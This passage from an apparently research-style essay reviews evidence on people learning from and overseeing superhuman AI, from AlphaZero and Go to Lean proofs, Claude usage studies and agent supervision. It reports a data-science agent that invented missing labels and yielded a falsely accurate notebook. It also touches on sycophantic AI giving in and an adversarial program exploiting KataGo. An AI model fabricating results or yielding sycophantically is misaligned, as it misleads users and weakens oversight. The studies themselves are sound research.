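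Elo ratings, which measure playing strength, give an idea of its size. A player rated D points below an opponent can expect to score

1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

points per game, counting a draw as half a point. Bilalić, Graf and Vaci (2024), in *Computers and chess masters*, put the best chess engines about 700 points above the best people, who would therefore score fewer than two points in 100 games. In Go, *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* gives 3,900 as a rating that no person has exceeded, and 5,185 for AlphaGo Zero, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind. Someone 1,285 points behind would score about one point in 1,600 games. This is an extrapolation, because programs that strong beat people every time and get their ratings by playing one another.

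Chess, Go and mathematics also have clear goals and reliable ways to check results, since a game ends with a result and a computer can check a formal proof. Single moves are harder to judge because nobody can be certain which move is best in a complicated position, so researchers judge them against a strong engine. Players who improve by this measure have usually started to play more like the engine.

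In these fields, a person can use a superior system to get results they can accept, to understand those results, or to become better at the field themselves. They can accept a result when they have good reasons to rely on it, such as a machine-checked proof. They understand it when they can explain why it holds and see which changes would make it fail. They have become better at the field when they can solve new problems without the system, which is close to the retained competence that experimenters measured in students.

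### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero had learned

AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, started with only the rules of chess and within hours could beat the best specialised chess programs of its time (Google DeepMind, 2026). In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) set out to find ideas in AlphaZero that people did not have and teach them to top players. The journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), describes their method.

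AlphaZero's neural network turns each chess position into a long list of numbers, and a search then explores possible continuations. Schut and colleagues compared the continuation that AlphaZero preferred with ones it rejected. They looked for a set of weights, v, that scored the preferred continuation at least as high as the rejected one at every step t:

v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t).

z⁺ and z⁻ are the network's numbers for positions in the preferred and rejected continuations. Many sets of weights can satisfy this, so the researchers chose the one with the smallest total size, which tends to set most of the weights to zero. They treated the result as a concept, something AlphaZero's plan has more of than the alternatives do. A concept found this way has no name or description.

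To test whether each of these candidates could be taught, the researchers took an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the finished version on fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They then kept a concept only if they could reconstruct it more accurately from patterns in AlphaZero's games than from patterns in human games. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, leaving fewer than two in 100 of the original candidates.

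The pupils were four grandmasters, whom the article describes as current or former world champions. Each received puzzles illustrating three or four concepts. They first tried some puzzles alone, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to them, and finally tried new ones. Nobody told them which concept a puzzle illustrated. An answer counted as right if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Right before | Right after | Change in percentage points |
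|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) | +22 |

The article gives the fourth player's gain as 6 points, which doesn't match the counts. The players improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but results this spread out imply a standard error of at least 0.3. Luck is still an unlikely explanation for the gain. If the puzzles were independent of one another, chance alone would produce an overall gain this large roughly one time in fifty.

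In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural central square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward, which provoked Black into pushing a pawn, and then brought it back to that central square. The pawn push weakens Black's king, so White can later give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still have the better position. Without the pawn push, the same sacrifice loses. The player who studied this concept solved none of four puzzles before studying it and two of four afterwards, and described an idea in another of the concept's puzzles as "not natural".

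The study had no control group of players, so it can't show that the concepts themselves made the difference. After seeing a dozen strange solutions, a grandmaster may simply start looking for strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think it less likely with players this experienced. They did include a control when testing the AI pupil, which learned more from positions chosen for a concept than from random positions in AlphaZero's games. A similar test with people would give half the players AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions.

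If the players did learn the concepts, they learned them without an explanation. Schut and colleagues concede that it may not be clear what the positions illustrating a concept have in common. The grandmasters could follow each plan once they saw it, and later found similar plans on their own, but nobody could state the general lesson. The method also selected ideas that another program could learn quickly, so it can't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) suggest that people may be unable to learn some of it. In a different chess model of grandmaster strength, they could detect human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in the early layers, but only 50–65% in the deeper layers, which contribute more to the model's strength.

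### Professional Go after AlphaGo

In March 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one. In the second game it played a shoulder hit on the fifth line from the edge, although players learn as children to play that move on the third or fourth line. In an interview quoted in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), David Silver, who worked on AlphaGo, recalls that some players thought the person placing AlphaGo's stones had made a mistake. AlphaGo had estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play the move, according to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*. Silver says the idea is now part of ordinary Go knowledge.

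From 2017, anyone could download a program of similar strength. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, examined what happened to professional play, using more than 5.8 million moves from 1950 to 2021. They had KataGo, a superhuman Go program, choose its own move in each position and estimate the chance of winning after its move and after the human's. They then calculated

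decision quality = 100 − (win rate after KataGo's move − win rate after the human's move),

with win rates in percentage points. Decision quality changed little for 66 years and then rose clearly after 2016. Players also began to leave known paths earlier. In each game, the researchers identified the first move that produced a sequence not found in any earlier game, and after 2016 this move tended to come sooner.

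Their regression also shows how the quality of these new moves changed, after adjusting for the player and the stage of the game. The figures below are differences in win rate, in percentage points, from familiar moves played before superhuman AI.

| | Before superhuman AI | After |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar moves | 0 | +0.60 |
| New moves | −0.61 | +0.50 |

Professionals' new moves used to be about 0.6 of a percentage point worse than their familiar ones. Afterwards the gap was about 0.1 of a point. One likely reason is that players could now test an idea on an engine at home before playing it in a tournament.

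Choi, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *How Does AI Improve Human Decision-Making?*, found a similar improvement in 750,990 moves from 2015 to 2019. Before the first strong program became public, the average professional move was 2.47 percentage points worse than the program's. Afterwards the gap shrank by about 0.76 points, or 30%, mostly through gains early in the game. The best evidence that the programs caused the improvement comes from South Korean players who were doing military service when the programs came out and had no access to them. Bilalić and colleagues describe a study in which these players did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did.

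### Imitation or understanding?

The players may have improved because they understood something new about Go or because they memorised the engine's top-ranked openings. Shin and colleagues argue that memorisation can't be the whole explanation. About 60% of the human moves differed from KataGo's top-ranked move, and the quality of those moves improved too. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, even though 99% of games no longer follow any recorded sequence by move 21. Players also responded better after an opponent departed from KataGo's top-ranked move, when a memorised sequence should no longer have helped.

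The competitive Go player tuesdaybornwhale argues in *Can superhuman AI help us improve?* that these tests are based on a misunderstanding of what Go players memorise. Early in the game the corners hardly affect one another, so players learn sequences for a single corner, not for the whole board. One of the writer's practice games differed from all known earlier games by move 7, yet both players were still playing from memory at move 36. In addition, a move that differs from KataGo's first choice may be one of ten that the engine rates almost equally, and a well-prepared opponent will know how to answer it.

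The critic's most important point is that the improvement stops at about move 60. Some of the same researchers had found this in earlier work, so in 2023 they studied only the first 60 moves. A full game lasts around 240, and tuesdaybornwhale considers the later moves more decisive. If players had understood why the engine's openings work, they would probably play better after move 60 as well.

Measuring mistakes by how much they change the chance of winning makes this harder to judge. On tuesdaybornwhale's computer, changing the score by one point on an empty board moves White's chance of winning from 60% to 44%. A small mistake early in a close game therefore looks serious, while a much larger one looks trivial once the game is nearly decided. This exaggerates the importance of openings and could hide some real improvement late in the game. Measuring mistakes in points would be a better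 test.

Two newer studies look beyond memorised openings, though neither settles the dispute. *Matilda* (2026) tested whether a program predicts people's moves better when it can look ahead as well as recognise patterns. Looking ahead improved its predictions of professionals' moves but hardly improved those of amateurs' moves. The improvement was about the same for professional games from 2014–15 and from 2025. It might well have changed if today's professionals were mostly reciting memorised engine moves, so they seem to be thinking ahead as before, though this doesn't show that they do it better.

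Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, measured how entangled positions are, meaning how much different parts of the board depend on one another, so that one move affects several fights. They divided the board into groups of stones and contested areas, and had KataGo estimate how an extra stone at a random point would change who controls each of them. Over the first 200 moves, professionals since 2016 have played more entangled games than those of 2000–2015, and come close to a strong engine's level.

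This change occurs in the middle of the game, where memorised corner sequences can't explain it. But the rise in entanglement began around 2008, eight years before AlphaGo. Entanglement is also not a sign of skill, since random moves produce more of it than good moves for most of the game. Cerioli and colleagues found that people still make more errors as fights accumulate. The safest conclusion is that professionals now play better openings, partly from memory, and more complicated middle games, but it is still unknown whether they play those middle games any better.

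### Fewer openings, and pupils who think they are learning

Professional Go players soon converged on many of the same new openings. *The dual edges of AI* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025) tracked the first eight moves in each corner across nearly 70,000 professional games from 2003 to 2021. The four most common patterns made up 8–13% of the total for years, then rose to as much as 37%. A standard measure of concentration rose from about 0.005 to 0.05, equivalent to a drop from about 200 equally popular patterns to about 20.

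This convergence is consistent with the rise in novelty, because players can depart from established sequences earlier and still all choose the same new ones. Agreement among professionals is also weaker evidence that a move is good than it was in 2010, because they have studied with similar engines.

Amateurs may overestimate how much they are learning when they use AI. In *how go players disempower themselves to ai* (2026), a teacher at an online Go school estimates that about half the pupils secretly used AI in at least one game and that one in ten did so habitually, even though these were practice games with no prizes or ratings. When stuck, these pupils would glance at a second screen where the engine was already running and play its move. In interviews they insisted that they were still making the decisions and improving. The teacher compares them with mathematics students who can follow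 each step of a proof but are lost when an exam sets simple algebra questions of an unfamiliar kind.

These are one teacher's impressions and nobody tested the pupils, but the mistake is easy to make because a good move often looks obvious once someone has pointed it out. As in the learning experiments, a player can find out whether she has learned it only by trying a new position without the engine, as the grandmasters had to do.

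### Who gains from a stronger engine

Chess players have had useful computer opponents since the 1980s. Bilalić and colleagues cite a study by Gaessler and Piezunka, which found that West German players, who could buy chess computers then, improved more than Soviet players, who could not. The benefit went to players the computers could beat, which suggests that an engine helps only people who are weaker than it is.

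Bilalić and colleagues then examined 11.6 million decisions by elite players from 1985 to 2021. They compared the 20 best players overall with the 20 best under 20 and the 20 best over 65. The best players improved gradually, while the juniors improved suddenly around 1999, when strong engines and the internet had become widely available. The arrival of engines based on neural networks in the late 2010s had no visible effect on the best players. Magnus Carlsen, then world champion, called AlphaZero his hero and changed his style, but he did not choose measurably better moves afterwards.

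One explanation is that older chess engines were already far stronger than any human, so an even better one had little more to teach. Go players had far more to gain in 2016 because earlier Go programs were much weaker than professionals. A wider gap therefore does not always mean more learning. It may matter more whether the program has become strong enough to correct the player, and whether the player can understand the correction.

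Evidence on who can make sense of the AI's output is mixed. The 2021 Go study found larger gains among younger professionals. In the later study of openings, the strongest tenth of players converged most on the new patterns. The ten most popular patterns made up 66.8% of their choices in 2021, compared with 52.6% among the weakest tenth, though adopting a pattern does not prove that a player understands it. Choi and colleagues suggest that strong players gain more because the engine gives a move and a probability but no reason, so pupils must work out the reason themselves. In professional shogi, or Japanese chess, by contrast, *AI, ageing and brain-work productivity* found that AI narrowed the differences in performance among players of the same age.

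How people use a chess engine may matter as much as who they are. *AI-powered mechanisms as judges* mentions an expert chess player who said he had learned a great deal from neural-network engines, and that others had not benefited because they used them wrongly. *Who Benefits from AI?* (2024) offers a hint about which uses help. Among 3,000 online chess players, the total number of games they had analysed with an engine had no clear link to how well they then played against people. Reviewing games they had lost was associated with slightly better play in the study's fullest statistical analysis, but not in a simpler one.

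An engine that explained its moves in words might help weaker players more. Language models can already write fluent commentary on a chess position, but a plausible reason for a move may have little to do with why the engine chose it. Schut and colleagues used example positions partly to avoid this problem. Researchers could test verbal explanations the same way, by checking whether players who read them choose better moves in new positions.

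### Playing alongside the engine

People can also play together with an engine. Garry Kasparov, who lost to the computer Deep Blue in 1997, tells the early history in *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010). In 1998 he played a match against Veselin Topalov in which each could consult a computer. A month earlier he had beaten Topalov 4–0 in ordinary rapid chess, but with computers they drew 3–3 because the machines cancelled out his advantage in calculation.

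In 2005 an online "freestyle" chess tournament allowed any combination of people and computers. Strong grandmasters entered with their own machines, but two American amateurs using three computers won. They were good at directing the engines to look deeper at the right positions. Kasparov concluded that weak players using computers with a good process could beat both a powerful computer playing alone and strong players using computers with a worse process.

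This result dates from 2005, when engines were only slightly better than the best people and still had weaknesses that a careful user could notice. Today's engines are rated about 700 points higher. If an engine's move is right 99% of the time, hardly anyone judging the moves unaided could meet the override condition. So the result doesn't prove that a human and a machine together will always beat the machine, though people often cite it as proof.

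No tournament with current engines seems to be as well documented, so this conclusion rests mostly on the size of the gap. Correspondence chess, in which players have days to think and may consult engines, provides some indirect evidence. Nearly all games between its leading players are now draws, so a person's contribution has little chance of affecting the result. People probably still add something by deciding which openings to investigate and by preparing for particular opponents, but they probably add little or nothing when choosing between moves.

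Yet even a system this strong can have weaknesses. CHAI's *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failures Modes* describes a program that researchers trained only to exploit KataGo's. Normally a Go program learns by playing against itself, so its opponent improves as it does. This attacker instead played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned whatever moves beat that copy, whether or not they were good Go. One weakness it found involved groups of stones that form a circle, which someone who had only watched KataGo win would have had little reason to suspect. A commenter on the Go teacher's essay mentions a documented case in which a human player exploited this weakness against a live program.

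### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics has a better way to check answers than chess or Go. Lean, a programming language for formal proofs, has a strict built-in checker. In 2023, Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, found a small error in one of his own papers while translating it into Lean. An expression involved dividing by zero in one particular case. The error was easy to fix, but he had missed it when he wrote the paper.

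Even after Lean accepts a proof, people have to check that the formal statement matches what they meant. Suppose someone asks for whole numbers that satisfy a³ + b³ = c³ and forgets to exclude zero. An AI can give the useless answer 0³ + 1³ = 1³, and Lean will certify it because it is correct. Mistakes in a research-level statement are harder to see.

In November 2026 the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem in quantum computing, using a research system that ran an unreleased Anthropic model. *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (The Quantum Insider, 2026) reports that the system found the proof on the third day of a run.

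The conjecture is about formulas, called polynomials, that add and multiply n inputs, each of which is 1 or −1. The degree, d, is the largest number of inputs multiplied together in any term. The formula's value, p, must always lie between 0 and 1. An input's influence measures how much p tends to change when that input flips. The claim is that at least one input has

influence ≥ C × (variance of p / d)^k,

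where C and k are positive constants that are the same for every such formula.

Someone reading the formal version has to check that C does not depend on n. If it did, the theorem would be easy, because a standard argument shows that some input has an influence of at least the variance divided by n. Lean would accept a proof of either version. The reader also has to check the definition of influence and the condition that p stays between 0 and 1. These checks take expertise, but far less than finding the proof.

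Earlier work by people explains why the result matters, which Lean's certificate for the conjecture would not show by itself. The chance that a quantum computer answers "yes" is a polynomial of this kind, with degree at most twice the number of times the computer reads the input. An ordinary computer can estimate that chance by reading the most influential input, simplifying the polynomial, and repeating until little uncertainty remains. This doesn't take too many steps if there is always an influential input. So on most random inputs, a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions with exponentially fewer reads than an ordinary one.

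Scott Aaronson (2026), one of the two researchers who posed the conjecture, reports in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* that human experts have also gone through the proof and understood it. The certificate was already enough for accepting the theorem, but working through the argument let the experts see which ideas the proof depends on and where else those ideas might apply.

### Judging what a result means

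The second case needed a different kind of human work. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers presenting an internal Claude model's results on lattice cryptography, a family of codes meant to withstand quantum computers. One paper describes a new attack, and the other three support the security of some lattice systems. Lean had checked the proofs, according to *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (The Record, 2026).

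The main result is a quantum algorithm that solves certain lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time, which means that the number of steps grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size but far more slowly than exponentially. For a problem of size 1,024, an exponential method might need 2^1024 steps and a quasi-polynomial one 1,024^10, which is 2^100. Such an algorithm could make a code insecure or not affect it, depending on which lattice problems the code relies on and how large they are.

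Banks and governments needed to know whether the codes they were adopting were still safe, and no theorem in the papers could settle that alone. In the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a panel of cryptographers found that the attack does not break the two main US standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. They expected the attack to improve, and advised organisations to continue moving to codes designed to resist quantum computers. Three days after the papers appeared, the US standards agency NIST said it remained confident in its standards.

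The panel's prediction that the attack will improve is a professional judgement, and a later discovery could prove the panel wrong about the standards too. Machine checking still made the panel's work easier, because members could concentrate on what the results meant instead of searching the proofs for errors. The treasurer would need this kind of help even if a program could certify every calculation in her report, because someone would still have to decide whether the calculations describe her building and what the cooperative should do about them.

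### Understanding a proof, and getting better at mathematics

People can accept a proof, and even write one, without fully understanding it. In 2020 the mathematician Peter Scholze asked the Lean community to check a difficult theorem of his because he was not completely sure of the proof. Six months later they had verified the part that worried him most. In *Half a year of the Liquid Tensor Experiment* (2021), Scholze says he had not originally understood why his argument worked. Following the formalisation made him realise that its central step turned a hard problem about real numbers into an easier one about whole numbers.

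Scholze learned this from a project in which people discussed the formal proof as they wrote it. If an AI delivers a finished proof in Lean, its readers miss those discussions and have to reconstruct the idea themselves. They can ask the AI for an explanation, then test it by removing an assumption and predicting which step of the proof will fail. They can check that prediction in Lean without relying on the AI.

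In his essay *There's more to mathematics than rigour and proofs*, Tao describes how mathematics students begin with informal intuition, then learn to work rigorously, and eventually return to intuition, which by then they can back up with rigorous argument when they need to. A machine-checked proof is rigorous, but a reader still has to build the intuition herself.

Nobody has yet measured whether AI proofs help mathematicians do this, and the two cases are only weeks old. Researchers could test it by adapting the chess study's design. They could give mathematicians unsolved exercises close to a new theorem, let half of them study the AI's proof and the other half a different proof of similar difficulty, and then have everyone try new exercises without AI. Lean could mark the answers. In Go, professionals' moves improved within a year of the first strong program's release, but nearly a decade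 later players still disagree about how much of that improvement comes from understanding.

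## Observation: how people use AI in conversations and at work

Most people who use AI can't check its answers with a final score or a proof checker. Researchers can still learn something from users' conversation records and from screen recordings of users at work, although these seldom show whether the AI was right.

### What people do with an answer

Anthropic's AI Fluency Index, published in February 2026, is based on 9,830 conversations from one week on its Claude.ai website. Anthropic used a language model to check each conversation for the 11 behaviours that are visible in a chat, so the index omits others, such as being honest with colleagues about AI's part in the work. In 85.7% of the conversations, people built on earlier replies instead of accepting the first one. In these conversations, users were 5.6 times as likely as in the rest to question Claude's reasoning and four times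 as likely to point out missing context.

Much of this difference could come from conversation length. If each user message had a 1% chance of questioning the AI's reasoning, a conversation with two user messages would include a challenge 2% of the time, and one with 12 would include a challenge 11.4% of the time, or 5.7 times as often. Questioning an answer is also one way of building on it, so the two measures overlap. Anthropic's advice to stay in the conversation is sensible, but these correlations don't test it.

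About one conversation in eight produced what Anthropic calls an artifact, such as a document, a program or an interactive tool. In these conversations, people were 14.7 percentage points more likely to clarify their goal and 14.5 points more likely to specify a format. But they were 5.2 points less likely to notice missing context, 3.7 points less likely to check facts and 3.1 points less likely to question the reasoning. A polished result may have reassured them. They may also have checked the result outside the chat, by running the program or showing the document to a colleague. Some artifacts, such as a page layout, contain few facts to check. The sample leaves out single-question chats and probably contains many early adopters.

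A larger study, *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), looked at whether people take more care when more is at stake. It covered 249,834 Claude.ai conversations from two weeks in April and May 2026. To protect users' privacy, Anthropic ran the analysis and gave the Stanford researchers only totals for groups of similar conversations. A language model rated each task by how hard the result would be to undo, who would see it and how much harm a mistake could do.

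| Stakes | Example | Share of tasks | Conversations in which users mainly adapted the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ephemeral | Personal notes | 20% | 46% |
| Operational | Draft presentation for a team | 24% | 49% |
| Consequential | Client email that needs careful wording | 44% | 60% |
| High stakes | Regulatory filing | 12% | 52% |

High-stakes tasks made up about 8% of all conversations. Shao and colleagues stress that 56% of tasks were at least consequential, but that category is broad enough to include an awkward email, and their percentages exclude the third of conversations that involved no real task.

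People put more effort into high-stakes conversations. These lasted 12.4 turns on average, compared with 6.5 for ephemeral ones, and users took the output unchanged in 13% of them, compared with 21%. In the top tier, users also adapted the output less and asked for explanations more than in the tier below. Shao and colleagues take this as a sign of close scrutiny in their results, but in their conclusion they worry that oversight weakens where it matters most. The data fit both readings, since a person who asks for an explanation of a contract may be preparing to check it or may only want reassurance.

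For *KOLAB*, Hayati, Setiani and colleagues (2026) made screen recordings of 50 professionals from 40 occupations using Claude and other AI tools on their own projects, 115 hours in all. An architect, for example, asked Claude for a floor plan and then rebuilt it in design software, keeping the zoning but changing how people would move through the lobby. Of the 692 AI outputs the researchers followed, the professionals used 65.9% unchanged, modified 19.1% and rejected 15.0%.

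The two studies count different things, because someone can accept several outputs unchanged and still rework the whole. Shao and colleagues assumed that unchanged use was even rarer than their figures suggest, since people may edit the output after leaving the chat, but the recordings give reason to doubt that assumption.

### Who leads, and who learns

Shao and colleagues also rated human agency, or how much the person directs the work, on a five-point scale from the AI acting alone to complete human control. In 72% of conversations, the person led and the AI assisted. In 18.2%, the AI did all or nearly all of the work. That share was highest for slide presentations (58.7%) and low for personal medical guidance (4.9%).

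People can direct a conversation with an AI without being able to judge its replies. A patient may ask one question after another about a diagnosis, for example, and be unable to check any of the answers. Medical conversations may score high on human agency mainly because only the patient can describe the symptoms and decide what to ask next. Scores on this scale are therefore weak evidence of how well people cope when the AI knows far more than they do.

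The same study reports that Claude taught the user something, for instance by explaining a concept or working through a problem step by step, in 67% of conversations where the user was trying to learn. In 30% of all conversations the user was not trying to learn anything, so the overall share is 47%. Only 15% of the teaching took place in academic work, and health and software each accounted for 18%.

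Nobody tested what these users remembered. People may differ in how they use the teaching. Claude taught about equally often across the study's 19 countries, but users in countries that scored higher on government readiness for AI asked for explanations more often (a correlation of 0.54) and used Claude's output directly less often (−0.46). Shao and colleagues see a risk that AI will build skills in some countries and replace judgement in others. The study covers only 19 countries and has no information about who uses Claude in each, so differences in occupation or education could also produce this pattern.

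### When a conversation goes wrong

In 49.7% of the conversations, something slowed the user down, which Shao and colleagues call friction. In 42.0% of these cases, the user left something out and the AI then misread the request. The AI alone caused the friction in 38.6%, and the user alone in 19.4%. Users actively tried to fix the problem in 78.7% of cases.

When users challenged the AI's reasoning, it led to clarification, refinement or learning 81.5% of the time. Correcting a factual error did so 76.8% of the time. Rewording the same request tended to work less well.

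Challenges to an AI may succeed less often than they appear to, because a sycophantic AI can end a disagreement by giving in. The larger problem is that unnoticed errors cause no friction. If the treasurer accepts a wrong heat-loss figure, her conversation will look smooth. A wide gap in capacity between a person and an AI could therefore reduce friction while making the results worse.

All these figures also depend on how a language model rated the conversations. Shao and colleagues compared its ratings with their own on ten conversations per question, taken from a different collection, and revised the model's instructions until the ratings matched on all ten. Even if the ratings had matched without any revisions, ten conversations would be too few to rule out a model that is right only three times in four.

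### Conversation or management

Ethan Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship at the University of Pennsylvania, argues in One Useful Thing's *Management as AI superpower* that as agents take on longer tasks, the valuable skill is delegation, which means explaining what one wants, setting limits, defining what counts as finished and evaluating the result. The essay predates the Fluency Index, but it conflicts with treating back-and-forth conversation as the main sign of fluency. His evidence is a class of mostly executive MBA students, few of whom had ever written code. In four days they got much further towards a working start-up than earlier classes had in a semester, and he credits their experience of management and of their own fields.

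He also offers a way to decide when to delegate. Let H be the hours a task would take the person, A the hours needed to instruct the AI and check its work, and p the chance that the result is acceptable. If the person tries the AI once and does the task herself when it fails, she saves on average

pH − A

hours, so delegating pays if p is greater than A/H. For a seven-hour task with a 72% chance of success, two hours of instructing and checking would still save about three hours. Clearer instructions raise p, and better evaluation lowers A.

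By this standard, someone who gets a good result from one careful brief is more skilled than someone who needs ten rounds. The second person's chat would probably show more signs of fluency by the Index's measures, though. The CollabSkill study gives Mollick some support, since workers who described the task well got higher marks and the number of messages made no clear difference. One reader of his essay objected that repeated rounds are not just wasted time, because explaining an idea and evaluating the result often change what a person wants.

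The formula also assumes that checking reveals whether the work is acceptable. Mollick's students could recognise a bad financial model or medical report in their own fields. For the treasurer's heat-loss estimates, p would be only the chance that the result looks acceptable to her.

### How experienced users supervise agents

Time spent with an agent and knowledge of the task are both kinds of experience, but they seem to have different effects. According to Blockchain News, Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code, its programming agent, let it act without asking permission in about 20% of sessions. People who had used it for around 750 sessions did so over 40% of the time. They also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

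The two changes are compatible, because someone who approves every action has little need to interrupt, while someone who lets the agent run has to watch for trouble and step in. But longer stretches of work also offer more occasions to interrupt, and according to The Decoder, the veterans do not intervene much more often. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic's text as reprinted by The Greek Courier, notes that the default settings required approval for each action, so some users may simply have taken a while to change them. People who had bad experiences may also have stopped before reaching 750 sessions.

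People who approve each of an AI agent's actions may not be supervising it carefully. Anthropic reports in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that users approve 97% of permission requests, and suggests that reviewing them can become a habit. Most requests are probably for safe, routine commands, so a careful reviewer might also approve nearly all of them. If one request in 100 is dangerous, the approval rate can't show whether the reviewer catches it. Anthropic, which sells Claude Code and has an interest in reducing interruptions, says that auto mode, which lets the agent work without these requests, did at least as well as manual review on every measure the company tested.

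Knowledge of the task is more clearly linked to results. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. On average, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. A language model rated how much each user seemed to know about the task. An accountant who had never written Python could count as an expert if she knew exactly which accounting rules the program must enforce.

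An instruction from a novice typically set off about five actions by the agent, and one from an expert about 12. Novice sessions ended in verifiable success, such as a program passing its tests, 15% of the time, compared with 28–33% for users rated intermediate or higher. When a session ran into trouble, novices abandoned it without producing any code 19% of the time, compared with 5–7% for everyone else. Most of the advantage came from moving beyond novice level, so a working knowledge of the subject may be nearly as useful as mastery.

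The model rated expertise partly by whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user, and it judged success from the same transcript. A knowledgeable person whose session went badly could therefore look like a novice. A short test of the user's knowledge before the session would avoid this. Occupation, which the model inferred from other clues, made much less difference than rated expertise. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for everyone else.

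### A flaw in a finished notebook

Large collections of transcripts can't show what a user understood. Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, observed 20 data scientists, designers, product managers and software engineers at a large technology company, who thought aloud as they worked. Each used the same AI agent and had 30 minutes to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company. They had to hand in a notebook, a document that combines code, results and explanation.

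The data did not record whether anyone had left, and the agent was told this in its instructions. Working alone, the agent made up the missing information from the rest of the data and then "predicted" it from the same data. For example, if it labels everyone who works late and attends few meetings as a leaver, then trains a model to predict those labels from hours and meetings, the model will seem over 90% accurate because it has learned the agent's own rule. Such a model provides no information about who will really leave. Data scientists call this flaw label leakage.

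The flaw appeared in 11 of the 20 notebooks, all of them among the 15 that got as far as a trained model. None of those 11 participants noticed it, although four were among the more expert. Only two people, both data scientists, showed they were aware of the problem.

People who delegated more to AI completed more of the task but understood less of it. Two researchers rated how involved each person stayed, and higher ratings correlated with less complete notebooks (−0.59) and better understanding (0.73). Two designers met every requirement for completeness but scored zero on the questions about what they had made. Three of the eight experts also scored zero. One of them had handed the work to three further agents and ran out of time before reviewing it.

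It is less clear that delegation made the work worse. The notebooks of people with better understanding scored higher for validity, 62% compared with 51%, but chance could explain the difference. Participants also didn't have time to spend half an hour exploring the data and still finish. With a whole day, some might have done both.

People who began with more trust in AI finished more confident in their work (a correlation of 0.68), but their notebooks were not detectably more complete or valid. This suggests that their extra confidence was poorly calibrated, though with only 20 people, the study could easily have missed a moderate link between trust and quality.

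Seven of the 12 less expert participants stayed less involved than they had said they would, and none stayed more involved, which is a reason for caution about surveys of how people want to use agents. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 289 American adults about tasks ranging from booking travel to emotional support. Many were happy for AI to do much of the work if they could oversee it or keep the final say. Having the final say did not help Ma and colleagues' designers find the flaw.

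Two easy checks also failed. One participant had agents criticise each other's work, and another asked the agent whether it had met all the requirements. Both got complete notebooks, but neither discovered the leakage. In a separate exercise without AI, participants reviewed someone else's flawed analysis. Most spotted errors that were visible in the wording, but none noticed that a passage about a negative correlation was based on a figure of −0.005, which is practically zero. People could practise comparing each claim with the number behind it, which takes less expertise than building the model.

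These are early findings from one company and one task. They resemble the treasurer's position more than most do, because many participants were using an agent for work they could not have done alone. But someone who knew the subject could still have caught the flaw, so the study does not cover cases where no human expert could.

### Experienced doctors without their AI

Ma and colleagues tested understanding within the hour, while a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues looked for a loss of skill over several months. Four Polish colonoscopy centres had introduced an AI system that highlights possible growths on the screen. When working without the system, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of colonoscopies in the three months before the AI was introduced and 22.4% in the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

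A fall of six points is worrying and is unlikely to be due to chance in who was examined. It fits the idea that doctors had come to expect the AI to point things out and searched less carefully without it. But the study had no comparison centres without AI, so anything else that changed at the same time could be responsible. The centres performed 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, and busier doctors may look less carefully. Patients in the second period may also have been less likely to have adenomas.

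Another reason for doubt is that doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the examinations with AI, which is also below the earlier rate without AI. Either the doctors had lost so much skill that the AI only partly made up for the loss, or something other than skill had changed.

Researchers could separate these explanations by introducing the AI at randomly chosen centres first and following the others over the same months. They could also show doctors recorded examinations with known adenomas before the AI arrives and again a year later, which would hold the patients constant and remove the pressure of a busy clinic. If performance recovered after a few weeks without AI, that would suggest a lapse of attention more than a loss of skill.

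### What people report about their own thinking

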